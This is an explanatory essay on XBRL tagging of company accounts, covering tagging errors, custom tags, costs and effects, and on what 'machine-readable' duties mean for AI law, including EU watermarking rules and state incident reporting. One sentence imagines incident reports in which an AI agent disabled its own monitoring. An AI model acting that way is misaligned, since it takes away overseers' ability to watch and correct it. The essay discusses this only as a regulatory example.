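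The SEC required machine-readable reports from the largest companies first. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016), the first phase covered companies with at least $5 billion of publicly held shares. Other large companies, with more than $700 million, followed in 2010, and smaller ones in 2011.

Suppose a company's annual report gives its revenue as 325, in a table headed "millions of dollars". The tagged figure looks roughly like this:

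```
<ix:nonFraction name="us-gaap:Revenues"
    contextRef="year_2025" unitRef="usd"
    decimals="-6" scale="6">325</ix:nonFraction>
```

The name comes from a taxonomy, a shared dictionary of accounting terms. The next entry points to the company and period, and the one after it to the currency. `decimals` shows that the company rounded to the nearest million. `scale` is the power of ten by which a program multiplies the number, here 10⁶, so the program reads the "325" that people see in the report as $325,000,000.

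Companies at first filed the tagged figures separately from the report that people read, so the two could differ. Weaver's *Interactive Data Reporting Urged for All Public Companies* describes the June 2018 rule that required companies to put the tags inside the readable statements, as in the example.

### Errors that pass the checks

A validation program can confirm that a tag is in the taxonomy, that its value is a number and that the period has valid dates. It can also check that figures add up. If the company reports $200 million from goods and $125 million from services, the total should be $325 million.

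Suppose somebody enters a scale of 3 instead of 6, so that revenue is reported as $325,000 instead of $325 million. The tag is still valid. If only that line is wrong, checking the sum will reveal the mistake. If the whole table has the wrong scale, the sum still checks out, because 200,000 + 125,000 equals 325,000. A comparison with the previous year's report would catch the error, because revenue would seem to have fallen by 99.9%.

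An informal review by Alex Rapp, co-founder of the data company Calcbench, found that errors of scale were still the most frequent problem in XBRL filings in early 2015, Compliance Week reported in *Errors Persist Into 2014 Year-End XBRL Filings*. Many companies did not seem to realise they should check for such errors.

The overall error rate was never very high. The trade magazine CFO reported that the first 500 or so companies made thousands of tagging mistakes in their first year. Those mistakes affected about 1% of tags, and a program could have corrected most of them, including figures with the wrong sign. But at that rate, a report with 300 tagged figures would contain three mistakes on average, and an investor's program might use any of them. The share of filings with errors in basic details, such as the year-end date, later fell from nearly 5% to about 2%, according to Financial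 Executives International, which called these errors easy to detect and prevent.

People cannot easily notice mistakes in the tags. NC State University's *Accuracy Essential to XBRL Financial Filing Program* describes a study of companies that had tried XBRL voluntarily before the rule. The researchers warned that users "will not visually recognize the errors", especially if they rely on software to analyse the figures.

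Companies also had less reason to get the tags right than the printed accounts. Compliance Week reports that the 2009 rule left the tagged files out of the certification that company officers must sign, did not require an auditor to check them, and limited companies' liability for them until October 2014. In *For the EU, Lessons to Be Learned about Digital Filings* (2021), the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, was still calling for audits of the tags. It pointed out that investors were using data nobody had to audit.

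The same article found errors of scale in early filings under the European Single Electronic Format, the EU's version of the requirement. European companies started about a decade after American companies but still repeated one of their most common mistakes.

### Tags that companies invent

The taxonomy can't contain a term for everything a company might report, so the SEC lets companies create custom tags. A software company might create `xyz:CloudSubscriptionRevenue`, for example. The tag is valid, but a program that compares `us-gaap:Revenues` across companies won't find a figure reported under the custom tag.

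The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a running analysis of custom tags, quotes the rule that a company may create one "if and only if an appropriate tag does not exist". A program can check whether a tag is in the taxonomy, but deciding whether an existing tag would have been appropriate takes an accountant's judgement. This second check, which keeps reports comparable, is therefore the hardest part of the rule to automate.

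Custom tags, which have no standard meaning, have remained common. In 2018 they made up 16% to 18% of the tags that the SEC's staff counted, depending on the type of company, and in 2020 19% to 21%. XBRL US (2025), a consortium that supports the use of XBRL in the United States, reports an average of 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024. In 2021 the SEC's staff slightly changed which tags they counted, so the older and newer figures aren't strictly comparable, but there has been no large decline.

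Some of these custom tags are justified. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates* looked at companies that had invented more than half of their tags in 2013, and staff generally found that the larger companies' custom tags were appropriate. But about 96% of the companies were smaller, and their accounts should generally be simpler and easier to fit to a standard, so complexity is unlikely to explain most of the high rates.

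A ban on custom tags would remove the legitimate ones too. Companies would have to put unusual items under the nearest standard term, and programs would compare figures that mean different things without any sign of a problem. Anyone who writes a schema for an AI system faces the same choice. If a payment record has no field for unexpected information, the system has nowhere to note that a supplier's bank details have changed. A free-text field gives it somewhere to note the change, but a program can't test what it writes there.

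### What companies paid

Small companies had the most reason to worry about the cost. XBRL US (2014) surveyed 14 firms that prepare XBRL filings for others, covering 1,299 small listed companies, or about a third of the total. Of these companies, 69% paid $10,000 a year or less, 8% paid more than $25,000 and none paid more than $50,000.

A second survey covered 1,032 small companies in 2017. XBRL International's *New study* reports that the average cost had fallen by 45% in three years and the median was $2,500. The share of companies paying $5,500 or less had risen from 30% to 69%.

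Both surveys came from XBRL US and the American accountants' association, which have an interest in the format's success. The surveys also counted outside firms' fees but not the time of a company's own staff. A large fall in fees over three years is still plausible, because the work is repetitive and software can do more of it each year. The cost of filling in a form should fall even faster for AI systems.

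### Who benefited

The SEC hoped that XBRL would help small investors, who could not afford to have staff copy figures out of reports. The early evidence suggests the opposite. Accounting researchers compared companies that had to adopt XBRL with similar companies that did not yet have to, before and after the change. Their measure was the bid-ask spread, which is the gap between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell a share. Dealers widen it when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. The estimate is:

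> effect = (change in spread at XBRL companies) − (change in spread at similar companies)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. Spreads widened at the XBRL companies relative to the others around the publication of annual reports. Trading also fell, particularly in small trades. A likely explanation is that large investors had the software and staff to use the new data and small investors did not, so the rule increased large investors' advantage, which it was meant to reduce.

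The study period overlapped with the financial crisis, but leaving out banks and other financial companies made little difference to the results. The harm seemed to shrink somewhat in later years, so the study is good evidence about how a new format can work when few people have tools to read it, and weaker evidence about XBRL today.

It is unclear how many investors used the data. In a Columbia University survey of 26 analysts and investors, published in 2012, 8% used XBRL data, which is about two people. CFA Institute's *Structured Data Benefits to Small Companies* (2018) reports that SEC computer logs recorded 12.5 million accesses to 5,016 XBRL filings between mid-2012 and early 2015. The study was a response to the argument that Congress could exempt small companies because nobody read their XBRL files. An average of about 2,500 accesses per filing is hard to reconcile with that argument,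 although someone who opened a file may not have used it in a decision.

XBRL also changed what companies reported. In *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, Blankespoor (2019) found that companies put more figures in the footnotes to their accounts under the mandate. A company has more reason to publish a number if readers can find it easily.

The SEC may have gained the most. One study compared companies that had to put tags inside their reports with companies that did not yet have to. The SEC was more likely to send the first group letters questioning their accounts, and the difference was greater in its busy season, which suggests that the tags saved its staff time. The letters also covered more topics, and the SEC took less time to respond. More questions do not necessarily lead to better accounts, but a program that can scan reports first is clearly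 useful to a regulator with thousands of them to read.

### Three duties under one phrase

A law on "machine-readable" AI output could impose any of these duties:

| Duty | Question a program helps to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the output's origin | Did an AI system produce this? | A hidden pattern in an AI-written news story |
| Report on the system | What has the developer disclosed? | A developer's report of a safety incident |
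| Make the content checkable | Does this output have a stated property? | A tax calculation with a proof that it follows the rules |

XBRL belongs mostly to the last row, because a program can check the figures in the accounts against each other. AI laws have so far concentrated on the first two rows.

### Marking where an output came from

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark the audio, images, video and text their systems produce in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect the content's origin. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, and that period has now ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide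 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't specify a technique. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, finished in June 2026, sets out the details for companies that choose to sign it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports in its *EU AI Act Update* that the Commission has judged the code adequate for showing compliance, and that companies that don't sign may expect closer scrutiny.

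Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) explains that no single marking technique currently meets all the Act's requirements, so the code generally calls for at least two. One is metadata, information attached to a file. The other is usually a watermark, a pattern in the content itself. In text, the watermark can be a slight preference for certain words that a detector can recognise.

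Copying a paragraph into an email removes its metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone for ordinary text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that text of up to 200 tokens needs no watermark. A short text contains too few word choices to show a pattern reliably. Metadata on other content must carry a digital signature and a time stamp, which make tampering evident. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, points out that the code also forbids signatories to remove marks from material that users feed into their systems.

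XBRL had one taxonomy from the start, but each AI provider may use its own watermark and detector. A journalist with a suspicious video would have to try every detector. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a readable signpost in the content indicating which detector to use. Regulators, journalists and independent researchers must get free access with no limit on volume.

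*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that experts rejected the claim that watermarks would make AI writing worse, and that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text. Some people had worried that watermarks would worsen writing much as a required format can worsen a model's reasoning.

A watermark makes a text's origin checkable without changing its content. The false claim that court cases over invented citations fell by 75% would carry the same mark as the corrected version. The exemptions also show that the marking duty has little to do with accuracy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exempt translations, captions and source code from the duty in Article 50, according to Stephenson Harwood. The law firm William Fry says the Commission treats code as a technical output.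 That is reasonable for a law meant to prevent deception about what is real, but code is also the kind of AI output that programs can check most thoroughly.

### Reporting on the system

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of the content used to train them, and the EU has a standard form for each. Asking every provider the same questions makes them easier to compare, but many of the answers are free text, and no dictionary like XBRL's defines the terms. A program could find the answer about data sources in every summary but couldn't tell whether two providers had counted the same things.

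The Digital Omnibus comes a little closer to an XBRL-style requirement by letting national bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about AI systems "in accessible language and machine-readable format". The provision doesn't name a schema, however, so a file that software can open and search may be enough to comply.

American state laws rely on documents that people read. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced AI to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. A report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain statement of what happened, but the law doesn't prescribe a data format. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also centre on published frameworks and incident reports.

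Tags would be of limited use while there are only a few such reports, because officials can read them all. If reports arrived by the thousand, as company accounts do, tags would let an official search for every incident in which an agent had disabled its own monitoring. By then, though, each state might have its own categories, and it is easier to agree on definitions before companies have built systems around different ones.

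### Requiring content that a program can check

None of these AI laws requires providers to put the content of an AI system's answers into checkable form. Some older rules have that effect in particular fields because they apply to a document no matter who wrote it. If a company has an AI system draft its annual report, the figures still need XBRL tags. Florida's new court rule on citations also covers AI-written filings, but it doesn't require a form that a program can check.

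A proposal for the missing duty comes from Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*. A regulator would publish a rule as a formula φ that a program can evaluate. If x is the input, such as a set of signed documents, and y is the AI system's output, then:

> y complies for input x exactly when φ(x, y) = 1

Suppose a tax authority charges nothing on the first €10,000 of income and 20% on the rest. For income x and tax y, the formula equals 1 if y = 0.2 × max(x − 10,000, 0), and 0 otherwise. For an income of €30,000, a tax of €4,000 complies and a tax of €3,000 doesn't. Real tax law has many more conditions, so the AI system would supply a proof with its answer for an independent program to check.

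Before acting on the answer, the person or company responsible would record a cryptographic commitment to the question, rule, answer, proof, time and version of the checking program in a ledger that nobody can alter. The commitment would keep the contents private until an audit, but prevent anyone from replacing an embarrassing answer later. XBRL has no equivalent, and such a commitment would address a practical problem with AI systems, which may give a different answer each time somebody asks.

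Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, the behaviour of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. They exclude ordinary prose because no formula covers it. They also do not address whether the inputs are genuine or whether the regulator wrote the right rule. If a taxpayer left out €5,000 of income, the proof would be valid but the tax would be wrong.

### How far accounts are a precedent

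Accountants had agreed on what revenue means long before XBRL put existing accounting definitions into a form that programs could read. Even so, about a sixth of tags still fall outside those definitions. Law or contract also fixes most of the terms used in taxes and payments. A developer's estimate of how likely its model is to deceive its users has no such agreed definition. A regulator could create a tag for that estimate, but two companies might both enter "low" after running entirely different tests, and the tag would make their answers look comparable.

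Company officers certify the printed report and auditors examine it, and both can get into serious trouble if it is false. At first, the SEC exempted the tags from certification and most of that responsibility, which was odd because the tags were the version of the accounts that programs would read. It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the errors, since carelessness and poor software would have caused some anyway.

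Nobody certifies most AI output, such as a chatbot's answer to a medical question, and the provider can hardly review each of the billions of answers its system produces. But a company that files an AI-written tax return or pays an invoice through an AI assistant is already answerable for the result. A rule could make that company responsible for the machine-readable record as well as for the document that people see.

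Companies also report every year, so a program can compare each report with the last one. The thousandfold fall in revenue is easy to spot because last year's figure is on file. The same comparison works for a supplier whose monthly invoice jumps from €1,280 to €12,800. It doesn't work for a one-off question, such as whether a new contract protects the buyer, where a program may be able to confirm only that the record is well formed.
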